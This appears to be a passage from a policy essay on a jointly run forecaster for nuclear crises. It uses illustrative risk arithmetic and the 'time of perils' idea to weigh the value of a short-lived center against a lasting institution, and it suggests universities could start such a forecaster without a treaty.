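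The two kinds of war are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* takes up Thomas Schelling's description of brinkmanship as a "threat that leaves something to chance". Each side deliberately chooses how long to stay in a crisis that neither fully controls. If a forecaster makes each day of a crisis safer, governments may stay in it longer. For example, if the risk of disaster is 1% a day, a ten-day crisis carries a total risk of about 9.6%. If the forecaster cuts the daily risk to 0.8% but the crisis lasts 13 days, the total rises to about 9.9%.

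### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan used "time of perils" to describe a period in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. People who study existential risk use the phrase to mean that humanity faces unusually high risk for a limited time, after which the danger will fall. If that is right, reducing risk during the dangerous period is especially valuable, but if the danger never falls, a temporary reduction mostly postpones the disaster.

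The benefit depends on how long the forecaster operates, as the illustrative risks from the previous example show. At 0.40% a year, the chance of a century without such a war is 0.996 to the 100th power, or about 67.0%. If the forecaster lowers the annual risk to 0.37% for the whole century, the chance rises to 69.0%. If the center closes after ten years and the old risk returns, the chance is 67.2%, about a tenth of the gain from a full century of operation.

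Now suppose the dangerous period lasts 20 more years, after which the annual risk falls to 0.02%, again an invented figure. The table shows how much a center that closed after ten years would add to the average wait for such a war.

| Annual risk without a center (illustrative) | Average wait at the final level of risk | What a ten-year center adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40% forever | 250 years | About 9 months |
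| 0.40% for 20 years, then 0.02% | 5,000 years | About 14 years |

The center does the same work in both rows, but it is worth far more in the second because the people it protects go on to live in a much safer world. That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the risk will fall, which would require a change such as nuclear forces that no longer need to launch quickly, or reliable control over advanced AI. Someone who sees no such change coming has less reason to focus on the next ten years and more reason to build an institution that lasts.

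Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument for hurrying fits the second row, since they think that AI is creating the greatest dangers now and that even small differences in timing could matter. But a short dangerous period also leaves less time to negotiate. The US–Russian data exchange was still under discussion after ten years, and a forecaster that took as long to approve would miss at least half of a 20-year dangerous period.

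Universities in the two countries could start without waiting for a treaty. They could agree on a shared list of questions and publish the results of a forecaster that used only public information. The governments would not have to use it, and it would have no access to their notices or inspections unless they chose to share them. American seismometers were in Kazakhstan within two months of a similar private agreement in 1986.
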